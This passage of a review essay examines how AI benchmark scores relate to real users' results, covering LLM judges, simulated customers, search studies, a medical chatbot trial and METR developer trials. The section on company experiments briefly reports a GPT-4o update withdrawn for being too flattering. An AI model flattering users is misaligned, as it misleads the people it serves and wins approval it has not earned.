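Thousands of votes can average out this kind of noise, which is the main argument for using a crowd, but they can't remove a bias that most voters share. If people tend to prefer confident answers to hesitant ones, more votes will only shrink the margin of error on a ranking that favors the confident model. Private testing distorts the rankings further, because companies can test several versions and publish only the one voters liked best.

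### Language models as judges

A language model can replace the voters too. Researchers give it one answer to judge, or two to choose between, and instructions on what counts as good. People then influence the result only through those instructions and what the model learned about human preferences in training.

LLM judges became popular partly because early results were good. According to the review of earlier work in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), strong judges agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time on general chat. The same review lists several weaknesses. Judges can be swayed by the order in which they see two answers, and they tend to favour text that they wrote or that resembles their own. A judge that gives the same verdict every time may also be consistently wrong. In one study, two small models gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only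 weakly with those of a human panel.

Judges do best when the question is concrete. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) asked a yes-or-no question about whether a chatbot's response showed a specified kind of bad behaviour. The judge agreed with human annotators 86.7% of the time, almost as often as the annotators agreed with one another (88.9%), though the comparison covered only 90 responses.

Vaguer qualities are harder to judge. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared people's ratings of 300 pieces of model behaviour with those of a panel of judges. The correlation was 0.60 for how guarded a response was but only 0.14 for how deferential it was. Averaging the ratings for each model improved agreement substantially. As with BLEU, a judge may be good enough to compare models on average but unreliable on a particular conversation.

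Some published comparisons also make judges look better than they are. Researchers often measure how closely a judge matches the median of several people's ratings, then compare this with how closely individual people match one another. A median is easier to match than a single person's rating because it smooths out individual quirks.

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) made a fairer comparison by checking each person against the median of the other raters. It reanalysed three software benchmarks, in which people had rated summaries of code, descriptions of changes to a program, and the readability of code. On all three, the judge reported as best in the original study did worse overall than a person. Three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, brought no consistent improvement.

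Some judges had appeared to do better than people on items that divided the human raters. He and colleagues found that much of this apparent advantage could come from how researchers select the items. If they pick items because certain raters disagreed, those raters will look inconsistent, but someone outside the group won't necessarily. To check this, they put a human rater in the judge's place, and that person seemed to have the same advantage on the code summaries.

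Disagreement among raters is a problem for anyone who wants a single right answer. When nine students rated the readability of code, their agreement was only 0.23, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A judge that matched their median would still have disagreed with many of the people who might read the code.

Model judges are nevertheless improving quickly in some fields. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie et al., 2025) reports that large language models were good at ranking whole translation systems, but older metrics that use reference translations beat them on single passages. A year later, the best model judges led on both, although the organisers had changed the measure used for single passages.

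The Tencent team's model judge agreed with the experts' standard on 59.9% of pairs, more often than seven of the team's ten annotators did. The team built the judge and had an interest in the result, but the standard was based partly on the annotators' own scores, which should have helped the annotators. A good model judge can therefore be a reasonable substitute for an average rater, though not for a user.

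### Simulated users

Some researchers have tried to keep the conversation but simulate the user. In τ-bench, a popular test of customer-service agents, a language model plays a customer who wants to change a flight or return an order. The agent can read and change a database but must follow the company's rules. After the conversation, a program checks whether the database is in the right state.

A simulated customer can ask follow-up questions and react to mistakes, which a fixed list of prompts can't do. But it has no money at stake and no time pressure, and it tends to write like a language model.

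In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured the difference by having 451 people play the customers in 165 of these tasks, then repeating the tasks with 31 language models as the customers. The agent was GPT-5.2 in both cases. It succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable ones.

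The transcripts suggest why. People often wrote very short messages and left out details, so the agent had to ask for them. Short messages made up 29% of people's turns but 1% of GPT-4o's when it played the customer. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its turns, compared with 15% for people. Other simulators supplied names, email addresses and order numbers before the agent asked.

More capable models were not reliably better at imitating customers. Four models trained specifically to behave like people or simulate users did no better overall. When Zhou and colleagues gave a simulator instructions based on their findings, some of its behaviour became more realistic, but it resembled people less overall.

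In the same study, GPT-5.1 rated the agent as much more human-like than the people who had talked to it did, and also gave higher ratings for whether customers would use it again. Participants considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the program checking the database had marked as failures, and considered it a failure or only a partial success in 33% of those that the program had passed.

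In these disagreements, either the participants or the program could be wrong. A customer can be pleased with a refund that breaks the company's rules, or fail to notice that the agent changed the wrong order. The program could not tell a botched task from a correct refusal. A company would need to know both whether the agent did the right thing and whether the customer thought so.

Seshadri and colleagues found that results also depend on which model simulates the customer. When they changed only the simulator, the same agent's success rate on τ-bench's shopping tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%, so a developer could gain almost nine points without improving the agent.

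They then chose 18 tasks of varying difficulty, on which the agent had succeeded half the time on average with simulated customers. With American participants it succeeded 45.2% of the time. The averages were close because larger errors in opposite directions partly offset each other. On the hardest tasks, the agent had failed every time with simulated customers but succeeded in 30.8% of attempts with people. On a group of moderately difficult tasks, it succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers and 39.0% with people.

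Part of this gap could be due to chance. Seshadri and colleagues measured difficulty with only five simulated runs per task, so some tasks probably had no successes because of bad luck. A new set of simulated runs would show how much of the gap remains.

In one study, an AI agent succeeded at 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated customers were also a less accurate match for the second group. A developer who tested only with simulated customers would not have seen that the agent served some people worse than others.

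Participants in both studies were paid to play a role, so they may have been more patient, or less determined, than customers who had lost a real parcel. Zhou and colleagues still consider simulation useful because it is fast and repeatable. They suggest that researchers use simulators to compare agents broadly, then repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people and report whether the agents' ranking stays the same.

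### Company experiments

Technology companies can test with real users on a scale that universities can't match. In an A/B test, a company randomly gives some users one version of a product and the rest another, then compares what the two groups do. Detecting a change from 60% to 61% takes about 75,000 people in total, which is a small fraction of a popular service's users. These people are doing their own tasks, usually without knowing about the test, so the company doesn't have to recruit them or ask them to role-play.

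Choosing what to measure is difficult. Companies can easily record how often people click, how long they stay and whether they come back, and these measures of engagement are often close to what the business wants. They show less about whether people benefited. Someone may spend longer with a product because it is useful, or because they can't find what they need. Radlinski and Craswell cite earlier work on a search engine for academic papers, in which common measures such as the share of searches without a click did not reliably reflect even large differences in quality.

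Users in an A/B test can also approve of a flawed model. In 2025, users in a trial liked an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI soon had to withdraw because it was too flattering.

Companies publish few of these experiments, because the results are commercially valuable and sometimes embarrassing. So outsiders can't tell how often a company tested for harm as well as engagement, or what it did when it found harm. As learning systems moved into search engines and social media, much of the testing with users happened inside companies, so a count of published papers would make such testing look rarer, and more fully displaced by benchmarks, than it was.

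## What happens when the same systems are tested with and without users

Outside companies, the main evidence on how benchmark scores relate to users' results comes from studies that tested the same system with and without users. Search researchers began a series of these comparisons around 2000 to check the well-established benchmark from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which NIST organises. TREC assessors decide which documents are relevant to each topic.

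Once the assessors have finished, a program can score any ranking method without anyone searching. A common metric is average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents come near the top of the list.

### Librarians and Cuban sugar

In *Do Batch and User Evaluations Give the Same Results?*, Hersh, Turpin and colleagues first used topics from earlier conferences to find the best formula for ranking documents. It had an average precision of 0.385, 81% higher than the older standard formula's 0.213.

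They then recruited 12 librarians and 12 graduate students to search old *Financial Times* articles for answers to six new questions. One question was which countries import Cuban sugar. Each person used one formula for three questions and the other for the rest, with the same screen throughout. The searchers had 20 minutes per question to save documents that covered as many answers as possible.

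The saved documents covered 33% of the known answers with the older formula and 39% with the better one. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.226), meaning two equally good formulas would produce a gap at least this large about 23% of the time. Hersh and colleagues concluded that tests with and without users "do not give the same results".

Their own figures support a weaker conclusion. The 81% gain came from the old topics. When they scored both formulas on the six new questions, the gain in average precision was only 17.6%, while the searchers' gain was 18.2%. The two tests therefore agreed closely on average, but the study was too small to show whether users benefited. Hersh, Moy and colleagues later titled a report on their 2002 experiments *More Statistical Power Needed*.

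The results for individual questions fit less well. All of the searchers' gain came from the question about Cuban sugar, where average precision had risen by 39%. On a question about falling birth rates, average precision more than quadrupled, but the searchers did no better. On two other questions, average precision fell, but the searchers did no worse. Some of this is probably due to chance, because there were so few searches per question.

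### How searchers make up for a poor engine

Turpin and Hersh ran a follow-up in 2001 in which 24 people had to answer factual questions. *The Good and the Bad System*, by Al-Maskari, Sanderson and colleagues, reports that the two search engines had average precision of 0.27 and 0.35, but people answered about as many questions with either. *User Adaptation*, by Smith and Kantor, adds that people with the weaker engine sent three times as many queries. The benchmark scored the results of one fixed query, but a person who got poor results could try another.

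Smith and Kantor tested how far people can compensate for poor search results. They asked 36 people to find good sources on 12 topics, using what they were told was Google. For four of the topics, a third of the participants saw results that began at Google's 300th instead of its first. Another third saw an erratic mixture, also mostly from far down the list. Both groups changed how they searched and were as successful as the participants who saw the normal results.

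An evaluation that counts only successes would rate the normal and degraded engines equally. But extra queries are a burden for someone who searches all day, and a person in a hurry might give up instead. Whether a better score "helps users" therefore depends partly on whether researchers measure effort as well as success.

Searchers can also fail to make full use of a good engine's results. In a University of Sheffield experiment reported in NIST's *Proceedings* (2000), searchers rejected more than half of the relevant documents they examined. Allan, Carterette and Lewis (2005) reported in *When Will Information Retrieval Be "Good Enough"?* that people stopped looking when they had found only about 60% of the answers, even when given highly accurate results.

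Allan and colleagues wanted to learn how much better a search engine must become before people benefit. They took real search results for 45 topics and corrected the errors a few at a time to produce lists at several levels of accuracy. Then 33 people used the lists to find answers. Better lists helped people find answers faster and make fewer mistakes, but over a wide middle range of accuracy the improvement made no significant difference. A static score that rises steadily through that range would suggest progress that few users could detect.

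### When scores and searchers agree

Al-Maskari and colleagues found a clearer benefit to users when they compared engines with larger differences in score. For each of 56 topics, they picked the best- and worst-scoring of three engines and had 56 students search with one or the other for seven minutes. Students saved an average of 3.4 relevant documents with the best-scoring engine and 2.2 with the worst. They also sent fewer queries and were more satisfied when using the best-scoring engine.

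The advantage shrank as the scores came closer together. In the quarter of topics with the smallest relative gap, the good engine's score was about 30% higher, and students saved 2.5 relevant documents with it and 2.3 with the other engine, a difference that could easily be chance. Turpin and Hersh had tested a gap of the same relative size. The experiment also picked the best and worst engine separately for each topic, which produces a stronger contrast than replacing one engine with another would. It therefore shows that large differences in score matter to users, but exaggerates how often such differences occur.

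People notice smaller differences when they see two sets of results side by side. Sanderson, Paramita and colleagues (2010), in *Do User Preferences and Evaluation Measures Line Up?*, showed 296 online workers pairs of result lists from 19 systems and asked which they preferred. They compared the answers with nDCG, a standard metric that gives more credit for relevant results near the top. Most workers preferred the list with the higher nDCG score in 65% of pairs and the list with the lower score in 27%. In the rest they had no preference. When both lists contained at least one relevant page, agreement with nDCG fell to 58%, and agreement with a cruder metric that only counted relevant pages in the top ten was 49%.

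Some workers had good reasons to disagree with the metric. Their comments mentioned advertisements, dead links and repeated results, all of which a metric based on relevance ignores. Asking for preferences is also cheap, since the whole study cost just under $60. But Sanderson and colleagues caution that a preference does not show whether people would search more effectively with the list they prefer. Someone who prefers the better list may still do as well with the worse one, for the reasons Smith and Kantor found.

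These experiments support using benchmarks to rank search engines that differ clearly. They also suggest that improving a score by 10 or 20% may change very little for the person searching.

### The first comparisons with language models

People do more of their work through back-and-forth with a language model than with a search engine. They can rephrase a request, ask for an explanation or edit what the model has written.

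*Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) introduced HALIE, a framework for testing this kind of interaction. The researchers had people use four models for five kinds of task: social conversation, answering quiz questions, solving crosswords, summarising text and inventing metaphors. They recorded how each interaction went and what the participants thought of it, as well as the final result.

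Models that scored better without users did not always produce better results with them. In the quiz task, the model that answered worst by itself was not always the least useful assistant. All four models are now obsolete, so the findings are of little help in choosing a current model. HALIE remains useful because it showed that researchers could test the same models both ways and compare the rankings.

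### Medical advice for the public

*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that found the largest gap between results with and without users. Andrew Bean, who led the trial, also led the review of 445 benchmarks. Doctors wrote ten short stories about someone with a medical problem, and 1,298 people in the UK imagined themselves in that position. They had to say what might be wrong and what to do, with choices ranging from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance.

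The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine. The researchers also gave the full stories directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
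| People using a model | at most 34.5% | at most 44.2% |

People who used a chatbot were no better than the control group at choosing what to do and worse at naming a relevant condition. A hospital that looked only at the first row might have expected people to do better at both with the chatbot.

Accuracy fell at several points in the conversations. Participants often left out details from the story they had been given. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only about two-thirds of conversations or slightly more, well below their rate when given the full text. Even when a model mentioned one, many participants did not include it in their final answer, perhaps because the model had suggested several other conditions too. Small changes in wording could also change the advice greatly. When two participants described similar symptoms of a bleed around the brain, the model told one to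 seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Neither a standard benchmark of medical exam questions nor conversations with simulated patients predicted these failures. However, the participants were healthy people acting out a story. Someone in real pain knows more about their symptoms than a story can convey and has a stronger reason to keep asking, but may also be too frightened to describe them well. The trial is strong evidence that the models' medical knowledge did not reach these participants, but weaker evidence of how often this happens to real patients.

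### How 95% becomes 47%

A simple calculation shows how an accurate model can produce poor results. Suppose someone with a rash asks a chatbot what to do. The advice helps only if three things happen in turn:

- The person mentions the details that the model needs, which happens 70% of the time.
- Given those details, the model recommends the right thing, which happens 95% of the time.
- The person recognises the right advice and acts on it, which also happens 70% of the time.

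The chance that all three happen is 0.7 × 0.95 × 0.7, or about 0.47. A static benchmark includes the details in the prompt and scores the answer without a user having to interpret it, so it measures only the model's 95%.

| | Gives the details | Model is right | Acts on the advice | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 95% | 70% | 47% |
| More accurate model | 70% | 99% | 70% | 49% |
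| Model that asks for missing details | 90% | 95% | 70% | 60% |
| Model that explains more clearly | 70% | 95% | 90% | 60% |

Raising the model's accuracy from 95% to 99% removes four-fifths of its errors but adds only two percentage points to the final result. The user's two steps leave far more room for improvement. A model that scores lower on the benchmark can also do better with users. If it is right only 90% of the time but gets the necessary details from 90% of users, the final result is 57%, ten points higher than with the original model.

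The numbers are invented, and the calculation simplifies real conversations. A model can sometimes answer correctly from incomplete details, and a person can reject bad advice or already know what to do, both of which would raise the total above 47%. The calculation also assumes that changing one step doesn't affect the others, but asking the user ten questions may produce better details and also make the user impatient.

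### The model in the test and the product in use

Some of the difference between a benchmark and ordinary use comes from the software around the model rather than from what users say. Researchers usually test a model through its API, which lets one program send requests to another. Most people use a website or app, where the company may add its own instructions, search the web or filter the answers.

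In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) put 401 benchmark questions to GPT-5.3 Instant through OpenAI's API and through the ChatGPT website. They asked each question three times in each of four conditions, for a total of 4,812 responses. About half the questions came from BBQ, a test of social bias, and the rest from SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge.

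| Correct answers | API | ChatGPT website |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ, web search off | 81.9% | 79.1% |
| BBQ, web search on | 77.8% | 75.9% |
| SafetyBench, web search off | 88.5% | 85.9% |
| SafetyBench, web search on | 80.6% | 84.4% |

Without web search, the website was slightly less accurate than the API on both benchmarks. With search, accuracy fell in every case, and the website was more accurate than the API on SafetyBench. Testing the API without search would have overestimated the website's accuracy with search by about four to six points.

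These differences are modest. The paper describes the website's SafetyBench answers without search as roughly half as likely to be correct, but this confuses odds with probability, and the actual rates were 85.9% and 88.5%. The answers differed more in other ways. When both versions cited sources in the text, only 4% of the web addresses appeared in both. In one condition, the model answered each question three times and changed its answer at least once on 21% of them.

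Encarnación and colleagues involved no users, so their audit can't show whether the different sources changed anyone's beliefs. They also used the website without logging in, which excluded any information ChatGPT stores about regular users. Even a perfect study of how people respond to a model would be misleading if it tested a version they don't use.

### Accuracy and the performance of a team

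In many jobs the person is supposed to catch the AI system's mistakes, so one might expect the two to do better together than either alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) checked this in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 106 experiments. Each experiment had measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together.

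On average, people and AI together did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. Adding the AI helped when people were better than it, but adding people made the result worse when the AI was better, presumably because people overruled good advice as well as bad. Combinations did worse in tasks that required a decision and somewhat better in tasks that required people to create something, though few of the experiments tested creative tasks.

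The comparison with the better partner alone is often unrealistic. A chatbot cannot diagnose a rash that nobody has described, and a hospital may need a doctor to take responsibility regardless of the scores. The experiments also date from 2020 to mid-2023, so few tested anything like a current language model. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that an accurate system will perform at least as well with a human reviewer as it does alone.

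Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2021) went further in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* They argued that developers should sometimes accept lower accuracy in return for a better team. Consider a doctor who is right in 80% of cases, working with one of two systems:

- System A is right 90% of the time but gives no sign of when it is wrong. The doctor's best policy is to accept every answer, so the team is right 90% of the time.
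- System B is right only 85% of the time, but it is confident in 70% of cases and almost always right in those (99%). The doctor accepts the confident answers and decides the rest. The team is right in 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.8 of cases, which is about 93%.

System A would rank higher on an accuracy leaderboard, but the doctor would do better with System B. The example assumes that the doctor is just as good at the cases that are hard for System B and knows exactly when to trust it. Bansal and colleagues made similar assumptions, since they tested their idea mostly with a mathematical model of a user. Real people may accept a wrong answer because it sounds confident, which would remove much of System B's advantage.

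*Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), an earlier paper by Bansal and several of the same colleagues, examined what happens when a company improves a system that people already use. Users learn where the old version tends to fail. If the new version makes fewer mistakes overall but fails where users don't expect it to, they may trust it when it is wrong. The user and system together can then perform worse even though the benchmark score has risen. Bansal and colleagues proposed a metric that penalises new mistakes separately, so in this case a better static test would remove part of the problem.

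### Where a score is a good guide

Programming is the task where benchmark scores are most likely to predict how well people do with a model's help. Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this with *The RealHumanEval*, a website where more than 200 programmers solved coding problems. Some had a language model that completed their code as they typed, others could chat with one, and a control group had no model. The models differed in strength.

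Models with higher benchmark scores generally made programmers more productive, but a large gain in the score did not bring an equally large gain in productivity. The programmers' preferences did not correlate with how well they performed.

The rash example helps explain why scores predicted users' results better here than in the medical trial. The coding problems came with a complete written description, so users were unlikely to leave out an important detail. Users could also run the code, which made it easier to tell right answers from wrong ones and act accordingly. The first and third percentages are therefore high, and the result depends mostly on the model's accuracy.

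Benchmark scores should therefore predict users' results best when the request is complete, the user can check the answer, the models differ by a wide margin, and the test uses the same version of the product the public uses. This is an inference from a few studies in very different settings, and nobody has yet tested it by varying each condition separately.

### Developers who felt faster and were slower

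Work on a large software project meets fewer of these conditions. Much of what a good change requires may be unwritten, such as how the maintainers like their code organised, and they may still reject a program that passes its tests.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that METR, a non-profit evaluator, ran in early 2025 with 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. Each developer listed fixes and new features that their project needed. METR then randomly assigned each of the 246 tasks to allow or forbid the use of AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

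The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Economists and machine-learning experts predicted savings of 39% and 38%. But the tasks took 19% longer with AI. Afterwards, the developers still believed it had saved them 20%.

Earlier experiments had found the opposite. In one, developers finished 56% faster with AI, but they were building a very basic web server and could see the tests that their code had to pass. Becker and colleagues point out that this task is unlike most software work and probably resembles much of the data that language models are trained on.

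Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence that five contributed. Many were specific to the setting. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict standards, and the developers already knew them very well. A newcomer to the same code might have gained from AI. As Becker and colleagues note, the trial does not show that the models were useless for programming in general.

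METR also tested an AI agent working without human help. In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), the agent, based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, attempted 18 real tasks from similar projects. Its code passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of the tasks, and a benchmark that ran only those tests would have counted these tasks as finished. But none of the code was ready to add to the projects, because it lacked things like adequate documentation and tests of its own.

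### Whether stronger models have narrowed the gap

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. METR (2026) reported in February that these ten took 18% less time with AI, and that the new recruits took 4% less. But the data were compatible with anything from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers, and from 15% less to 9% more for the new recruits.

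The true benefit was probably larger, because the developers who expected most from AI were avoiding the experiment. Some declined to take part because they would have had to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without. Another completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged participation too.

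Some developers worked on one task while an AI agent worked on another, which made their time hard to measure. In a progress report, METR (2026) concluded that recent models speed developers up, but called this kind of trial unreliable. Researchers also use uplift studies to find out whether AI helps people with dangerous projects such as making biological weapons. Participants in those studies are less likely to have come to depend on AI.

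Surveys are easier to run than trials, and their results are more dramatic. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked technical workers how much AI had increased the value of their work. They estimated 1.3 times for March 2025 and twice for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. But the first trial was under way in March 2025, and developers in it thought they were faster when they were measurably slower. The results don't strictly conflict, because the survey asked about value rather than speed and covered different people. METR's staff, who knew about the trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group surveyed.

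In a newer study design, no one has to work without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to one of two Claude models, Opus 4.6 or the stronger Fable 5, and gave them eight hours of working time to make the same program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

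The pilot combines two useful parts of a benchmark, a fixed task and a result that a computer can measure, with human participants. It provides direct evidence that a stronger model can make a large difference to its users. But it was a small test of one task that suits AI unusually well, because the participants could measure the program's speed after every change. The comparison also doesn't show how either group would have done without AI.

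Software developers have therefore probably gone from losing time with AI to gaining it, at least on the kind of work in METR's trials. This does not show that the gap between users' results and benchmark scores has narrowed, because the scores also rose steeply over the same period and METR's trials did not measure both on the same tasks.

The evidence of a narrower gap is weaker for conversations with the public. GPT-5.2, which is much newer than the 2024 models that Bean, Payne and colleagues tested in the medical trial, still did worse with real people playing customers than with most simulated ones, partly because people left out details. A current model might ask a patient better questions and give one clear recommendation instead of a list, which would improve the two weakest steps in the rash example. To find out, researchers could repeat the trial with the same stories and a current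 model, since higher marks on medical exams would not show whether it does these things.

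## Attempts to bring users back into machine learning evaluation

Since the 1990s, researchers have tried to make machine learning take more account of users. Some built systems that people could steer, while others wrote advice for designers, proposed new kinds of tests, or tried to change what conferences and government agencies ask for. Much of this work succeeded in human-computer interaction (HCI) or in commercial products. Mainstream machine-learning researchers adopted less of it, mostly the parts they could turn into data.

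### Systems that share the work

In the late 1990s, HCI researchers were arguing over whether software should act on people's behalf or leave them in direct control. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research proposed combining the two in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). In a mixed-initiative system, either the person or the software can take the next step. Horvitz's example was LookOut, a program that read an email when the user opened it and estimated the probability that the user wanted to arrange a meeting. It could then do nothing, ask whether to help, or open the calendar and start filling in an appointment.

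The best choice depends on what each outcome is worth to the user. Suppose a user who wants an appointment gains 3 points when LookOut opens the calendar, and a user who doesn't want one loses 1 point. If LookOut asks first, the first user gains only 2 points, because asking takes longer, but the second loses only 0.2. If p is the probability that the user wants an appointment, the average gain is 3p − (1 − p) from acting and 2p − 0.2(1 − p) from asking. LookOut should therefore do nothing if p is below 9%, ask if it is between 9% and 44%, and act if it is higher. For a user who loses 3 points when the calendar opens by mistake, LookOut should act only if p is above 74%.

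The example uses invented numbers but follows Horvitz's reasoning. Labelled emails can show how well LookOut estimates the probability, but users have to say how bad each mistake would be. Horvitz also studied how long people spent reading messages of different lengths, so that LookOut could wait until the user had probably finished.

Mixed-initiative design became an established idea in HCI but had less influence on benchmarks, most of which give the model a complete question and score its answer. A model that responds with a sensible question gets no credit, even though the question might help a real user. Tests with simulated customers, such as τ-bench, at least let the model ask questions.

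In interactive machine learning, people help train the system. In *Interactive Machine Learning* (2003), Jerry Fails and Dan Olsen described Crayons, a tool for teaching a computer to recognise things such as hands in camera images. The user paints over parts of the hand and the background. The program trains on these marks, shows how it would classify the rest of the picture, and lets the user paint over its mistakes. This only works if training is quick, so a fast algorithm can be more useful than a slightly more accurate but slower one.

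In *Power to the People* (2014), Saleema Amershi and colleagues reviewed later studies and found that people did not behave as learning algorithms assumed. For example, when people trained a program with rewards and punishments, they tended to give more rewards than punishments.

Another example was active learning, in which a program chooses the examples for which its predictions are least certain and asks a person to label them. Researchers can test such a program without a person by taking the answers from a labelled dataset, but this assumes a person who answers every question correctly and never gets bored. When real people taught a robot that asked constant questions, they found the questions annoying and wanted more control.

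Machine-learning researchers used human feedback mainly as training data. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip using about 900 human judgments of which of two short clips looked better. Companies later used the same approach to train chatbots, with paid raters comparing answers. The raters had a great deal of influence over how models behave, but they were not taking part as users.

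### Advice for designers

Amershi, Horvitz and others at Microsoft then turned to product design. Their *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (2019) condensed more than 150 existing recommendations into 18. For example, a product should make clear how well it can do its job, and it should be easy to correct or dismiss when it is wrong. The team asked 49 design practitioners to look for examples of the guidelines in 20 popular products.

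This exercise tested whether designers could understand and apply the guidelines, not whether people do better with products that follow them. It also gave machine-learning researchers no way to compare two algorithms. But some of the guidelines depend on the model. A product can't show users how far to trust an answer unless the model's confidence is related to how often it is right.

Other researchers wanted to change how people choose and carry out machine-learning projects, under the name "human-centred machine learning". Chancellor (2022), in *Towards Practices for Human-Centered Machine Learning*, lists workshops on the subject at CHI in 2016 and 2019, and others at NeurIPS, but reports that the term had no agreed definition. Colleagues kept asking Chancellor whether it was enough to interview users or to use data that people had produced, and whether someone could contribute by exposing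 racial disparities in a system without building one.

Chancellor proposes practices that give human and social concerns the same weight as technical innovation. One is to ask whether machine learning is the right solution. Chancellor's team had considered building a system to keep graphic mental-health posts away from the people who moderate them, but this would not fix the moderators' other problems, such as unsafe working conditions. Designers of such systems also often don't ask the people involved what they want.

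Chancellor also argues that researchers should look beyond users. When an airport uses face recognition, the obvious users are the customs officer and the traveller. But the camera may also recognise people in the background, and the system may have been trained on photographs of people who never agreed to that use. A study of how well officers work with the system would miss any harm to these people.

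The idea is so broad that its success is hard to judge. A paper can be human-centred in Chancellor's sense because it examines fairness, even if the researchers only compared scores on a fixed dataset. Chancellor's main example of machine-learning researchers taking an interest is a workshop on fairness and transparency that grew into an independent conference, FAccT. That was a success for the subject, but it also gave researchers a reason to publish this work outside the main machine-learning conferences.

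### Testing explanations on people

Drummond had complained in 2006 that machine-learning researchers no longer cared whether people could understand what a program had learned. The concern returned in the 2010s under the name "interpretability", as companies began to use neural networks that nobody could easily explain. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim objected that researchers often called a model interpretable because it looked that way to them. They proposed three levels of evaluation:

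- **Application-grounded:** real users do the real task. Doctors might diagnose patients with and without the explanations, while researchers count their errors.
- **Human-grounded:** people do a simplified task. Participants without medical training might study an explanation and then predict what the model will say about a new case.
- **Functionally grounded:** nobody takes part. Researchers measure a property of the model that stands in for interpretability, such as how few rules it uses.

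Doshi-Velez and Kim considered tests without people appropriate when earlier experiments had shown that the measured property helps people, when a method was still immature, or when an experiment would be unethical. They also asked researchers to match their claims to their evidence, so researchers who only count a model's rules should not claim that it helps doctors.

One large study shows why measuring a property of the model is not enough. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran several experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and participants saw either how it calculated the price or only the result. The predictions were the same in every version.

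As expected, people who could see the workings of the simpler model were best at predicting its output. But they were no more likely to follow it when that would have helped them. People who could see a model's workings were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

A functionally grounded test that counted facts would have picked the right model for one purpose, but would not have shown which model was right for other purposes. The experiment was only human-grounded, because the participants were not estate agents and had no apartment to sell. The models were simple formulas, so the results may not apply to explanations of a modern language model. The results do show that "interpretable" can refer to several benefits, and that a model can provide one while making another worse.

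Two reviews have counted how often researchers test explanations on people. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2023), Meike Nauta and colleagues examined more than 300 papers that introduced an explanation method at major AI and machine-learning conferences over seven years. One in five of these papers tested the method with users, and one in three supported it only with selected examples. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025), by Ashley Suh and colleagues, reports a far lower rate of human testing, based on a keyword search that found more than 18,000 papers.

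The first figure better represents mainstream machine learning because Nauta and colleagues read papers that presented a new method. A keyword search also picks up papers that mention explanations only in passing, and it can miss user studies described in other words. Even one in five is low for a technique meant to help people understand something. Neither figure shows a decline, though, because neither review compared these papers with work from before benchmarks became dominant.

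### Scoring people and AI together

A more recent proposal would keep benchmarks but have people take part in them. In *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) call for more "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI solve tasks together. The name comes from chess, where a centaur is a human player working with a computer.

Haupt and Brynjolfsson argue that tests of AI systems working alone encourage developers to replace people, while tests of joint work, or centaur evaluations, would encourage them to build systems that make people more capable. Centaur evaluations would also measure helpfulness and interpretability directly. In the earlier example of the doctor with two diagnostic systems, the less accurate system would score higher in a centaur evaluation. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues make a similar case in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* and expect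 better outcomes for society if researchers test teams of people and AI.

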